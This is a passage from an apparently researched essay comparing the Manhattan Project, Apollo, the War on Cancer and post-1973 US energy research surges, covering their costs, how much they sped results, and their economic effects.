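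Lenfle and Loch report that experienced project managers react with distaste to the real story of the Manhattan Project, because it breaks the rule of finishing one phase before starting the next (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*, 2020). Other large projects have kept closer to that rule. Lenfle and a co-author found that the managers of Polaris, another famous American project, concentrated on controlling the design process.

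### How much sooner the bomb arrived

One way to estimate how much the surge sped up the bomb's development is to compare the United States with other countries. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and Britain tested its first in 1952. Taken at face value, these dates suggest that the surge brought the bomb forward by four to seven years.

The comparison with the Soviet and British programs is weak, and it could mislead in either direction. Soviet spies had thoroughly penetrated the Manhattan Project, British scientists had worked at all its facilities, and both countries knew from 1945 that a bomb was possible. Without the project, they would probably have taken longer. But the war had badly damaged the Soviet economy and strained Britain's, so the United States might have been faster than both even at a peacetime pace. The Soviet program was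 also a surge, employing about 600,000 people by estimates that Wellerstein has seen, so its date can't show how long the bomb would have taken with ordinary funding.

Germany is even less useful as a comparison, because it never tried to produce a bomb during the war. Wellerstein thinks the United States could easily have made the same choice. Bush and Conant had doubted that the bomb was worth the scientists it would take, and Roosevelt approved the program apparently without consulting anyone outside their circle. A more ordinary review might have delayed or stopped it. The program probably produced a bomb several years sooner than would otherwise have happened, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. Even a delay of a few months could have made the bomb too late for the war.

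### The mistaken belief in a German race

The United States hurried mainly because it feared a German bomb. Germany had a fission program, and in early 1942 its army reviewed whether to expand it. The reviewers judged a bomb technically feasible but too expensive, too risky and too slow to affect a war they expected to win soon. Germany kept only a small reactor program, having decided against a bomb a few months before the United States committed to building one.

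American leaders didn't know this, but by late 1944 they were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat. The project continued without a pause, and its target became Japan. Secrecy made it easier to change the purpose without a debate, because fewer than a dozen people were responsible for wartime policy on the bomb. Bush had also kept the project secret from Congress, so nobody had to defend the rising cost in public. The arrangement that let Groves respond to setbacks by spending more also prevented outsiders from asking whether the original reason for the project still held.

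The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had no bomb program. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition recalling that the project had begun as a defense against Germany. They asked that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. Einstein, who never worked on the project, later called signing the 1939 letter a great mistake, although he thought the danger of a German bomb had given him some justification.

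The belief that Germany might build an atomic bomb first was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, but the Allies took too long to check it. Reliable intelligence in 1942 might have changed the case for a $2 billion program, or at least its pace.

### One customer or many

The best-known objection to using the project as a model is in *Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin, 2010), which responds to calls for a Manhattan Project on climate change and argues that such a project would be a serious mistake.

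Their main point is that the government both developed the bomb and was its only customer. It needed a specific device and didn't have to persuade private buyers to adopt it. Clean energy has to win over power companies, drivers and farmers all over the world, who already own equipment that works and will compare its cost and reliability with those of any replacement. New technologies usually do badly in that comparison at first and improve as people use them. Mowery and colleagues therefore want policies that support early users, spread knowledge widely and make polluters pay, none of which the Manhattan Project needed. They also expect more political resistance, because new energy sources threaten established industries.

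This is convincing for problems whose solution depends on millions of separate purchases. It is less convincing where one organization will use the result and mainly wants it soon. Lenfle accepts that almost unlimited resources made the parallel approach easier, but argues that peacetime managers also face unforeseeable problems. For a sponsor in that position, the project is still good evidence that paying for several approaches, and building before the research is finished, can save time. The project dropped the centrifuge because other methods looked likely to work sooner, and scientists in the Soviet Union perfected it after the war. A buyer who cared about the price of enriched uranium might have waited for the centrifuge, but Groves's priority was speed.

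## The Apollo program

The Apollo program put the first people on the Moon in July 1969. Like the Manhattan Project, it began with fear of a rival. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and two months later an American attempt to launch one failed on live television. Congress created NASA, a civilian space agency, in 1958, but President Eisenhower did not want an all-out race. President Kennedy decided to pursue one after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space in April 1961, and on May 25 he asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade.

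The rival Soviet Moon program was real, unlike the German bomb, but its rocket failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972.

### How fast the money and the workforce grew

NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961, or 0.9 percent of federal spending, to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) also reports that the number of people contractors employed on NASA work grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while the agency's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300. Ten firms received nearly 70 percent of the contract money in 1965. Members of Congress complained that most of the money went to a handful of states, and NASA replied that it chose contractors for their competence.

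NASA could expand this quickly because the aircraft and electronics industries already employed many of the people it needed. It still had to compete for them. Goolsbee found that federal research money raised the pay of aeronautical engineers, which suggests that part of the budget went to higher salaries.

Spending peaked three years before the first moon landing, because designing and testing the equipment cost more than flying it. By 1970 NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to 1.9 percent, and from 1975 it stayed at 1 percent or less. NASA canceled three planned landings in 1970 and made its last one in December 1972. In its budget proposal the next year, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more money for it (The Planetary Society, *How much did the Apollo program cost?*).

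The later landings cost much less than the first. The United States had spent about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by July 1969 and $338 billion by the end of the lunar effort, so five more landings added less than $50 billion. They produced a good deal of science, but the United States had already won the race to the Moon, and Congress had little reason to pay for more.

### Known physics and visible tests

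In 1961 the United States was nowhere near able to reach the Moon, but the obstacles were mostly in engineering. The basic physics of rockets was old. An equation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903 gives the mass a rocket needs at launch:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / u)

Here m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass left after the fuel is burned, Δv is the required change in speed, and u is the speed of the exhaust. Getting from the ground onto a path to the Moon takes about 12.5 kilometers per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometers per second, the rocket must weigh about 23 times as much at launch as at the end. The real ratio of rocket to payload was higher, because tanks and engines have mass and the first stage burned a less efficient fuel. The Saturn V, NASA's Moon rocket, weighed nearly 3,000 tonnes and could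 send about 44 tonnes toward the Moon.

Engineers could estimate how big a rocket they needed before they built one. General Groves had no estimate nearly as good when he ordered his factories. Kantor said in an interview in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that Apollo "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development.

The difficulty was making millions of parts work together in vehicles that carried people. NASA told contractors who were used to mass production, where a few faulty items are acceptable, to get each item right the first time.

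Some problems did require new knowledge. Scientists knew so little about the Moon's surface that some thought astronauts might sink into it. NASA sent 21 robotic missions there in seven years, at a cost of about $12 billion in today's money (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). The Ranger probes took photographs until they crashed, the Lunar Orbiters mapped possible landing sites, and the Surveyors landed and showed that the ground was firm. In 1965 and 1966, ten Gemini crews practiced skills such as meeting another craft in orbit, which Apollo astronauts would have to do on their way back from the surface.

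The flights leading up to the Moon landing gave NASA an unusually good measure of progress. Each one tested a step of the final mission, and managers knew within days whether it had worked. The first six Ranger probes, for example, clearly failed. The Saturn V first flew in November 1967 with all its stages live, because NASA had decided to save time by testing them together. Astronauts orbited the Moon in December 1968, and in May 1969 another crew rehearsed the landing, descending to about 15 kilometers above the surface.

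The tests were less effective at revealing dangers nobody had thought to look for. In January 1967 a fire during a practice countdown killed three astronauts in their capsule, and NASA did not fly a crew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* notes that Apollo, like the bomb project, had a single clear goal and the government as its customer.

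### How much sooner the landing came

Without the surge in funding, probably no one would have reached the Moon in the twentieth century. No other country has landed people there, and the United States has not done so since 1972.

Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, gives some idea of what steadier funding can achieve. It has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, while Apollo's funding peaked at about $42 billion a year in the same prices. In March 2026, Dreier put the projected cost of Artemis at $105 billion by a first landing in 2028. Artemis would then have taken eleven years to Apollo's eight, at about a third of the cost.

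This doesn't show that a government willing to wait longer could have completed Apollo for a third of the price. Artemis uses launch sites, industries and experience that Apollo had to create, and work on its capsule and rocket began well before 2017. Dreier, whose employer campaigns for space exploration, thinks the more important difference is timing. Apollo's budget rose tenfold in its first few years, when engineers had the most problems to solve, whereas Artemis received roughly the same amount each year regardless of the problems it faced.

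### Why Apollo has so many prices

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, but other official figures put the cost at $19.4 billion. Dreier (2019) investigated the difference in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, using the agency's annual budget documents. He counted $20.6 billion for rockets, spacecraft and operations, and $5.2 billion for buildings, staff and the tracking network, which the lower official figure leaves out. The total is $25.8 billion, a figure he repeats in a 2022 journal article. Adding Gemini and the robotic missions brings the cost of the lunar effort to $28 billion.

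Converting this to recent dollars makes a much bigger difference.

| Method | Cost of Apollo ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Money as spent, 1960–1973 | 25.8 |
| Consumer prices, treating it all as 1973 money, in 2023 dollars | 177 |
| NASA's aerospace price index, year by year, in 2020 dollars | 257 |
| NASA's aerospace price index, year by year, in 2025 dollars | 309 |
| Same share of the US economy in 2020 | 655 |

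D'Souza and colleagues use a figure of $177 billion, which matches an inflation adjustment that treats all the money as if NASA had spent it in 1973. But NASA spent most of it in the mid-1960s, and consumer prices rose by more than a third between 1966 and 1973. Adjusting from 1966 instead gives roughly $240 billion, so much of the gap in the table comes from the choice of starting year.

The rest comes mostly from the choice of price index. A consumer price index tracks what households buy, so it gives an idea of what taxpayers gave up. NASA's index tracks the cost of aerospace projects, which has risen faster than consumer prices, as has the cost of medical research. NASA's index is the better guide to what repeating Apollo would cost, while spending as a share of the economy better shows how large a commitment the country made. Comparing Apollo with another surge requires using the same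 method for both.

### What the contracts did for the economy

Politicians often cite Apollo as proof that big research programs make the whole economy grow. Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this for manufacturing in *Moonshot*, an article in the *American Economic Review*. Faster growth in places with NASA contracts would not by itself show that the contracts caused it, because NASA looked for the most capable firms it could find, and those firms might have grown anyway.

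To identify places suited to space work without relying on NASA's choices, Kantor and Whalley used the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology. The Soviet Union had to solve the same problems as NASA but had almost no trade or shared research with the United States, so its choices were unlikely to reflect which American industries were about to boom. The economists searched American patents from before 1958 for text resembling the CIA's descriptions and used the results to score each industry in each county, such as electronics in Los Angeles County. They classed those above the median as having high space capability.

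They then made a comparison of this form:

effect = (G[space, high] − G[space, low]) − (G[other, high] − G[other, low])

G is the growth in an outcome, such as jobs, from before the space race to a later period. "High" and "low" refer to the capability score. "Space" means transportation equipment and electronics, the two industries that received nearly 90 percent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. The second bracket removes any advantage that a high score brought even in industries that got little NASA money. The 2023 version used data on 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. In those data, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups followed similar paths before Sputnik.

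Space industries in the suitable places grew 35 to 50 percent more than the comparison group in jobs, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials it buys). Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighboring counties. The favored firms made more because they had more workers and equipment, and did not become noticeably more productive. The effects were not much larger around 1990 than in the 1960s, though they should have grown if new technology had simply needed time to spread. By contrast, the effect of wartime research on patenting grew for 25 years, although patents and productivity measure different things.

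Kantor and Whalley also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending, of about 0.3. This means a dollar spent on the space program raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University, where Kantor works, gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for government spending.

The 2023 working paper was more favorable. It estimated a multiplier of about 1.6, close to other economists' estimates for government spending in general, and its summary described "meaningful economic effects". The published version replaced that estimate, and its summary describes "only modest economic effects". The benchmark also changed, from around 1.8 to less than 1, so the two multipliers may not measure quite the same thing. In both versions, Apollo did no better than ordinary government spending as a stimulus, and neither version found productivity spillovers.

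### The dispute over spin-offs

Supporters of Apollo point to technologies that other industries took up. NASA counts magnetic resonance imaging and remote sensing among the technologies it helped advance. The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that NASA's skill at coordination and the scientists' sense of purpose made its research unusually productive. But in 1966 the economic historian Robert Fogel doubted that a program with such a specific mission would produce much of commercial use. Surveys of space scientists published in 1972 suggested that NASA's contribution to most technologies had been incremental.

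The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, is probably the supporters' best example. American companies invented it in the late 1950s without Apollo's help, but early chips were expensive and had few buyers. NASA ordered large numbers for the computers that guided its spacecraft. Apollo11Space's *The True Cost of the Apollo Program* puts Apollo's share of American production at 60 percent at its peak, though this is an enthusiasts' website and the figure may not be reliable. These large orders gave manufacturers practice, which helped lower prices for later customers. But the Air Force was also buying chips for its missiles, so the industry would have had a large early customer without the Moon program. Apollo may have brought cheap chips forward by a few years, but it's hard to credit it with the whole computer industry.

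Kantor and Whalley's study is good evidence that Apollo did not make neighboring firms more productive, but much weaker evidence about technologies that spread across the country. They note that their estimate leaves out work at universities and NASA's own centers, benefits to other countries, and anything outside manufacturing, so it is probably a lower bound on spillovers. Leaving out universities may matter little, since they accounted for only 1.7 percent of NASA-related employment in 1965. Leaving out services such as satellite communications could matter more. The method also compares places and industries, so it would miss a benefit that reached all of them equally, as cheaper chips might have.

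One plausible reason spin-offs are scarce is that engineers have little incentive to make a part cheap enough for other buyers when a space program values only technical performance. *Defining Innovatisation* (Cornet, Chavy-Macdonald and Foray) describes this way of running a program, in which technical performance is pursued mainly for prestige and economic performance does not matter. The chip orders helped other buyers because the same product had uses elsewhere and became cheaper with volume. *Old Space, New Space* (Gaetani and Whalley, 2026) likewise suggests that the government's most important role in space innovation may be to create markets.

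Whalley advises judging a program like Apollo by how much people value its mission. Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $130 for each American alive in the mid-1960s, and whether beating the Soviet Union to the Moon was worth that is mostly a political question.

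## The War on Cancer since 1971

In his State of the Union address of January 1971, President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer, calling for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon." That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which began what became known as the War on Cancer.

The comparison with the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project was poor. Physicists understood rocket flight, and had at least observed fission, before large-scale funding arrived. In 1971 nobody knew how a normal cell turns into a cancer cell. Cancer is also hundreds of different diseases, so no single test could show that the research had succeeded.

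### Mary Lasker's campaign

The act's most important campaigner was Mary Lasker, a medical philanthropist who had wanted national health insurance in the 1940s. When President Truman's insurance plan failed, she turned to medical research, which Congress was more willing to pay for, as the historian Robin Scheffler describes in MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery*. During the 1950s, Lasker and her allies got Congress to quintuple the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that funds cancer research.

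By the late 1960s the Vietnam War was squeezing research budgets, and Lasker, a Democrat, was losing her connections in the White House. Lasker responded by taking the campaign to the public with the pharmacologist Solomon Garb, Scheffler told the Cancer History Project. The campaign promised a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976, according to an essay on the history site Bunk.

The act, whose text is on the National Cancer Institute's website, authorized $400 million for cancer research in fiscal 1972, rising to $600 million in 1974. It also let the institute's director send a budget request directly to the president. Congress voted somewhat less than the authorized amounts, but the institute's budget still grew from $181 million in 1970 to $379 million in 1972, according to the National Institutes of Health's *The NIH Almanac*. By 1976 it was $762 million, according to the National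 Cancer Institute's *Historical Budget Information*.

The National Cancer Institute's budget rose fourfold in the six years to 1976, or nearly threefold after consumer price inflation. The surge then ended, and by 1983 inflation had cut the budget's purchasing power by about a quarter. The institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations* lists the latest budget, for fiscal 2026, as $7.35 billion. In real terms that is only about two-thirds more than in 1976.

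### The search for a cancer virus

Some of the new money went to the Special Virus Cancer Program, which NCI had started in 1964 to find viruses that cause human cancer and make vaccines against them. Animal research supported the idea that viruses could cause cancer. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus could cause tumors in chickens, and in the 1950s other scientists found viruses that gave mice leukemia. In 1969 two of the program's leading scientists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, went much further and proposed that most cancers come from virus genes that people inherit inside their normal cells.

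Nobody had proved that a virus caused any human cancer. Scheffler searched the records for the discovery that had justified such a large program and found none. He compares the program to "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there." It cost more than $6.5 billion in 2017 prices over 15 years.

NCI managed the search with planning methods borrowed from the defense industry and funded it mostly through contracts. In fiscal 1973 it spent $42 million on 131 contracts, according to its reply to critics, reprinted by the Cancer History Project (1974). Many biologists resented this. The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, reported that the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria were among those who complained on national television that the cancer program was being funded at the expense of basic research. A committee under the biologist Norton Zinder recommended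 keeping the virus program but replacing most contracts with grants and spreading the work among more scientists (*Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, The Cancer Letter).

The program closed in 1978 without a vaccine or a proven human cancer virus, but it produced a great deal of knowledge about retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. Rous's chicken virus is a retrovirus that causes tumors through a single gene, *src*. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found nearly the same gene in the DNA of healthy, uninfected birds. The virus had picked up its copy from a chicken cell. This reversed Huebner and Todaro's idea, because it meant that cancer could begin when one of the cell's own genes went wrong, with no virus involved. Biologists call such genes oncogenes.

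Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that the program's own research led to this conclusion. Vogt (2026) notes in *Cancer Genes* that several oncogenes found through retrovirus research also became the basis of successful drugs. One such drug, imatinib, blocks the product of a gene first identified in a mouse retrovirus, and it turned a deadly form of leukemia into a manageable disease. American regulators approved it in 2001, long after the virus program's original deadline.

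Baker adds in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs* that the program supplied standardized cell cultures and virus samples that laboratories could not otherwise get, as well as methods that later helped scientists identify the AIDS virus. Baker directed NCI when the act passed, so he was defending his own record. But James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, also said the program was unfairly regarded as a failure.

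Researchers eventually linked viruses to several cancers. Infections, mostly viral, cause about one in six cancer cases worldwide, and vaccines now protect against hepatitis B, which can lead to liver cancer, and the papillomaviruses that cause most cervical cancer. The program was right that cancer vaccines were possible, but wrong about how much cancer they could prevent. Meanwhile, tobacco companies promoted virus theories to draw attention away from cigarettes.

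### A rising death rate

In the early 1970s, cancer killed about 190 to 200 of every 100,000 Americans a year, adjusted for age. By 1991 the rate had reached about 215. Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, attribute the rise mainly to cancers caused by smoking.

In 1986 John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at NCI for many years, and Elaine Smith reviewed the record up to 1982 in *Progress Against Cancer?*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted death rate from all cancers combined. By that measure, they wrote, the country was "losing the war against cancer." They acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers, but wanted research to shift from treatment to prevention.

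Defenders of the program preferred to cite survival rates. Five-year survival after diagnosis, relative to people without cancer, rose from 50 percent for patients diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 66 percent for those diagnosed between 1996 and 2003. But survival rates can rise without anyone living longer.

Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates without delaying any deaths, an effect statisticians call lead-time bias. If a man will die of a tumor at 70 whatever his doctors do, he survives for three years when symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67. If a scan finds the tumor at 62, he survives for eight and counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. Screening is also more likely to find slow-growing tumors because they spend longer at a detectable stage, an effect called length bias.

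Screening can also find tumors that would never have caused harm. If 400 of 1,000 patients survive for five years, the survival rate is 40 percent. If screening adds 1,000 people with harmless tumors, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 1,400 out of 2,000, or 70 percent, even though the same 600 people have died.

In 2000 Gilbert Welch and two colleagues compared trends for 20 types of tumor since 1950 and found no correlation between the change in a cancer's five-year survival rate and the change in its death rate. Survival tended to improve most for cancers that doctors were diagnosing more often.

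Bailar and Smith were right to prefer death rates, but combining all cancers hid a decline in deaths from cancers other than lung cancer. Lung cancer deaths were still rising because of cigarettes smoked decades earlier. Brad Rodu and Philip Cole later calculated that the death rate from all other cancers fell steadily between 1950 and 1998, by about 25 percent. This weakens the claim that medicine was making no progress, but it is little evidence that the War on Cancer worked, since the decline began two decades before the 1971 act.

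Bailar returned to the subject in 1997 in *Cancer Undefeated*, written with Heather Gornik. The death rate had started to fall, by 1 percent between 1991 and 1994, but was still 6 percent higher than in 1970. Bailar and Gornik attributed the important declines to less smoking and better screening, found the effect of new treatments "largely disappointing" and again called for more prevention. Two NCI officials, Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner, replied in the same journal, accusing such critics of defeatism despite real progress.

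### What caused the fall after 1991

The decline continued for much longer than readers of Bailar's articles would have expected. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the death rate fell 34 percent from its 1991 peak to 2023, resulting in 4.8 million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at the peak. The society still expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026. Because the rate rose before it fell, the improvement since the act is smaller. Philipson and colleagues put it at about 27 percent between 1971 and 2019, compared with a fall of roughly 66 percent in heart disease deaths over a similar period.

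The American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the fall in the cancer death rate to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. In 2006, two of the society's epidemiologists, Michael Thun and Ahmedin Jemal, estimated that less smoking explained about 40 percent of the fall in men's cancer death rate between 1991 and 2003.

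In 2024, Katrina Goddard and colleagues at NCI and several universities published a set of models that give the most detailed estimates of how many deaths prevention, screening and treatment each averted between 1975 and 2020.

| Cancer | Deaths averted | Due to prevention or screening | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% (less smoking) | 2% |
| Breast | 1.0 million | 25% | 75% |
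| Colorectal | 0.94 million | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | 100% | 0% |

Prevention and screening accounted for 80 percent of the 5.9 million deaths averted. The models compare the real world with one in which smoking, screening and treatment never improved and lung cancer deaths kept rising, so these figures are not an exact breakdown of the fall in mortality since 1991. The models also leave out leukemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, for which new drugs made an especially large difference. Even so, the figures support Bailar's emphasis on prevention.

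The funding surge appears to have caused only a modest part of the fall in cancer deaths. Scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, the US Surgeon General publicized the evidence in 1964, and Congress banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio before it passed the Cancer Act. NCI later paid for some antismoking programs, but smoking would have declined without the surge. The Pap test for cervical cancer was also in wide use before the act.

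Better breast cancer treatment is a more plausible benefit of the surge. In the 1970s NCI helped pay for trials showing that drugs given after surgery reduced the chance of the cancer returning. If the models are right, better treatment has since prevented about 750,000 deaths from breast cancer. Research in other countries also contributed, so the surge doesn't account for all the prevented deaths.

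### The $1.9 trillion estimate

The best-known estimate of the return on the War on Cancer is much more favorable. *An Economic Evaluation of the War on Cancer* (Sun, Jena and colleagues, 2009) estimated that better survival between 1988 and 2000 gave patients 23 million extra years of life, worth $1.9 trillion. Other economists usually credit the estimate to Darius Lakdawalla, the lead author of the version published in 2010.

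The calculation starts with the life expectancy of newly diagnosed patients, which was 3.9 years longer in 2000 than in 1988. An economic model then estimates how much a patient would pay for the improvement. The total benefit is

sum over years t of N(t) × [W(t) − C(t)]

where N(t) is the number of people who got cancer in year t, W(t) is the value of the longer life expectancy to each of them, and C(t) is the extra cost of treatment. For 2000 this gives 925,000 × ($322,000 − $37,000), or $264 billion. Adding the other years back to 1989 brings the total to $1.9 trillion.

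Sun and colleagues estimated that the $1.9 trillion benefit was about six times the cost of cancer research from 1971 to 2000, which they put at no more than $300 billion. They based the cost on NCI's spending of $82 billion, in 2006 dollars discounted to 1988, which they assumed was a quarter of all spending on cancer research. That assumption gives a total of $328 billion, which lowers the ratio only slightly.

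The survival gain is much more doubtful. Sun and colleagues tested for lead-time bias by assuming that tumors take up to three years to move from one stage to the next, and the result barely changed. But this test corrects only for tumors found at an earlier stage, not for those found sooner within the same stage or those that would never have caused symptoms. For all cancers combined, their data had only two stages, and the early one included every cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. Earlier diagnosis within that group would look like better treatment, which may be partly why they attribute 97 percent of the value to treatment.

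Their results for individual cancers are another reason for caution. Life expectancy rose by 3.6 years for breast cancer, 3.5 for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, 1.7 for colorectal cancer, 0.8 for lung cancer and 0.5 for pancreatic cancer. The gain for all cancers combined, 3.9 years, is larger than any of these. The most likely explanation is prostate cancer, which they could not analyze by stage with the data they had. A new blood test spread rapidly around 1990 and detected many slow-growing prostate tumors. Adding those patients to the total would raise average life expectancy even if no treatment had improved.

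The cancer death rate doesn't depend on when doctors diagnose the disease, and it fell by about 7 percent between 1991 and 2000. Some of the benefit to patients diagnosed in the 1990s would have shown up later, but this is still a small decline for a period in which patients supposedly gained almost four years of life.

Other choices make the estimate too low. It leaves out prevention and everyone diagnosed after 2000. It also values a year of life at about $82,000, while Philipson and colleagues use $580,000, based on figures federal agencies use to evaluate regulations. Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, helped fund the study behind the estimate and employed one of its authors. That is a reason to check the assumptions, but the survival data come from public registries.

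Even if the figure of $1.9 trillion were right, it would show only the average return. Suppose the most productive half of the research money, $150 billion, had produced 95 percent of the benefit. The other $150 billion would then have produced $95 billion, less than it cost, while the average return stayed the same. Sun and colleagues make this point, and say that spending on cancer research could be too high or too low. Their figure also covers all cancer research over three decades, including research that would have happened without the act, so it can't show what the increase of the 1970s achieved.

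### The Cancer Moonshot and recent cuts

In 2016 the Obama administration launched the Cancer Moonshot, led by Vice President Joe Biden, to make a decade's progress in five years. Congress gave NCI $1.8 billion for it between 2017 and 2023, about 4 percent of the institute's budget over that time and far too little to count as a funding surge. The Moonshot funded shared projects, such as a network of laboratories that map tumors cell by cell.

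When Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in 2022, he set a clearer goal, to cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. That requires the rate to fall about 2.7 percent a year, roughly twice the average decline since 1991. The Moonshot's dedicated funding ended in 2023.

For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Cancer Institute (NCI) budget by 37 percent, to $4.5 billion (NCI, *Congressional Justification FY 2026*). Congress instead raised the budget slightly. The institute still shrank from the equivalent of 3,298 full-time staff in 2024 to 2,702 in 2026 (NCI, *Congressional Justification FY 2027*).

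The NIH has also begun paying for every year of a new grant at the start, which uses up more of each year's budget. NCI plans to award 1,186 new and renewed research grants in 2027 at an average of $1.6 million, compared with 1,242 at about $0.6 million in 2026. It expects to cover part of the cost by capping what it pays for universities' overheads at 15 percent. The American Cancer Society has warned that federal cuts to research threaten future gains (Doherty 2026, *Latest ACS Cancer Statistics Report Outlines Notable Gains, Remaining Gaps*). If the cuts slow progress, any effect on the death rate probably won't appear for many years, since the drugs from oncogene research took about 25 years to reach patients.

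## The US energy research boom and bust after the 1973 oil crisis

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was arming Israel in a war with Egypt and Syria. The world price of oil roughly quadrupled within three months. In November President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan for the country to meet its own energy needs by the end of the decade. He set this goal "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project."

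Unlike the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, energy independence depended on private buyers, and the federal government did not control the price of the oil that new technologies had to compete with. The United States imported more oil in 1977 than in 1973.

### How spending rose and fell

Before the crisis, federal energy research was mostly on nuclear power. The Congressional Research Service counts $51.6 billion for nuclear research and $17.1 billion for coal, oil and gas research between 1948 and 1977, in 2016 dollars. *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) reports that total federal funding for energy research more than doubled between 1973 and 1976, and that funding for fossil fuel research grew about tenfold between 1974 and 1979. Congress merged several research programs into one agency in 1974 and made that agency part of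 a new Department of Energy in 1977.

The table puts figures from several sources into 2023 prices. They don't cover exactly the same programs, so only the large changes are reliable.

| Period | Federal energy research per year ($ billion, 2023 prices) |
|---|---|
| 1948–1977 average, nuclear and fossil only | 3 |
| 1978 | 18 |
| 1995 | 5 |
| Early 2020s, clean energy only | more than 9 |

The figures for 1978 and 1995 come from the American Physical Society's *R&D Priorities Within the Department of Energy*, and the latest figure comes from ITIF's *US Energy Department RD&D Budget*. The first row includes the early years of the surge, so spending in most years before 1973 was probably below that row's average.

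The surge ended because oil prices began to fall in 1981 and President Reagan, who took office that January, preferred to leave energy to the market and wanted to abolish the new Department of Energy. The budget for energy efficiency research fell from $443 million in 1981 to $213 million in 1982, and to $146 million by 1989. These figures, in 1999 dollars, are from the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a review that Congress requested.

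### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Synthetic fuels are substitutes for oil and natural gas made from coal or from oil shale, a rock that releases oil when heated. Germany had already fueled much of its wartime air force with synthetic fuel made from coal, but cost remained the main obstacle. After the Iranian revolution raised oil prices again, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to help private firms build plants. Congress set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and allotted $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available immediately.

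In *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, the economist Hans Landsberg explained what went wrong. A plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would have cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and used about 7 million tons of coal a year. Nobody had built one, yet meeting the first target required ten, all working at full capacity within seven years. Landsberg thought the corporation should have aimed to learn which processes worked. Managers could not use a target in barrels to measure success until a plant costing billions was running. They saw themselves as investment bankers and judged applicants mainly on their creditworthiness.

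When oil prices weakened in 1982, companies withdrew from synthetic fuel projects. At the start of 1983 only two major plants were under construction, according to Resources' *Synfuels*. Together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels of oil a day, and both had received government help before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed. The Congressional Research Service (1983) wrote that reaching 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

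The corporation committed little of its money. Landsberg lists price guarantees of $120 million for a plant in California and $620 million for one in Louisiana, plus $400 million that the corporation administered for the Energy Department. These add up to about 1 percent of the $88 billion, and the government owed nothing on them unless the plants produced fuel. The department's own guarantee of a $1.5 billion loan for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota was riskier. The owners abandoned that plant in 1985, leaving the government with the debt and the plant. It was still turning coal into gas in 1990, when its new owner told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that it was the biggest success of the alternative fuels effort, but gas sales could not cover the cost of building it.

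In 1985 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to end the corporation's funding, as Time reported, and it closed the following April.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor turns the common form of uranium into plutonium, producing more fuel than it uses. In 1971, two years before the oil crisis, Nixon promised a working demonstration by 1980. Government forecasters expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, which would have made uranium scarce and breeders valuable.

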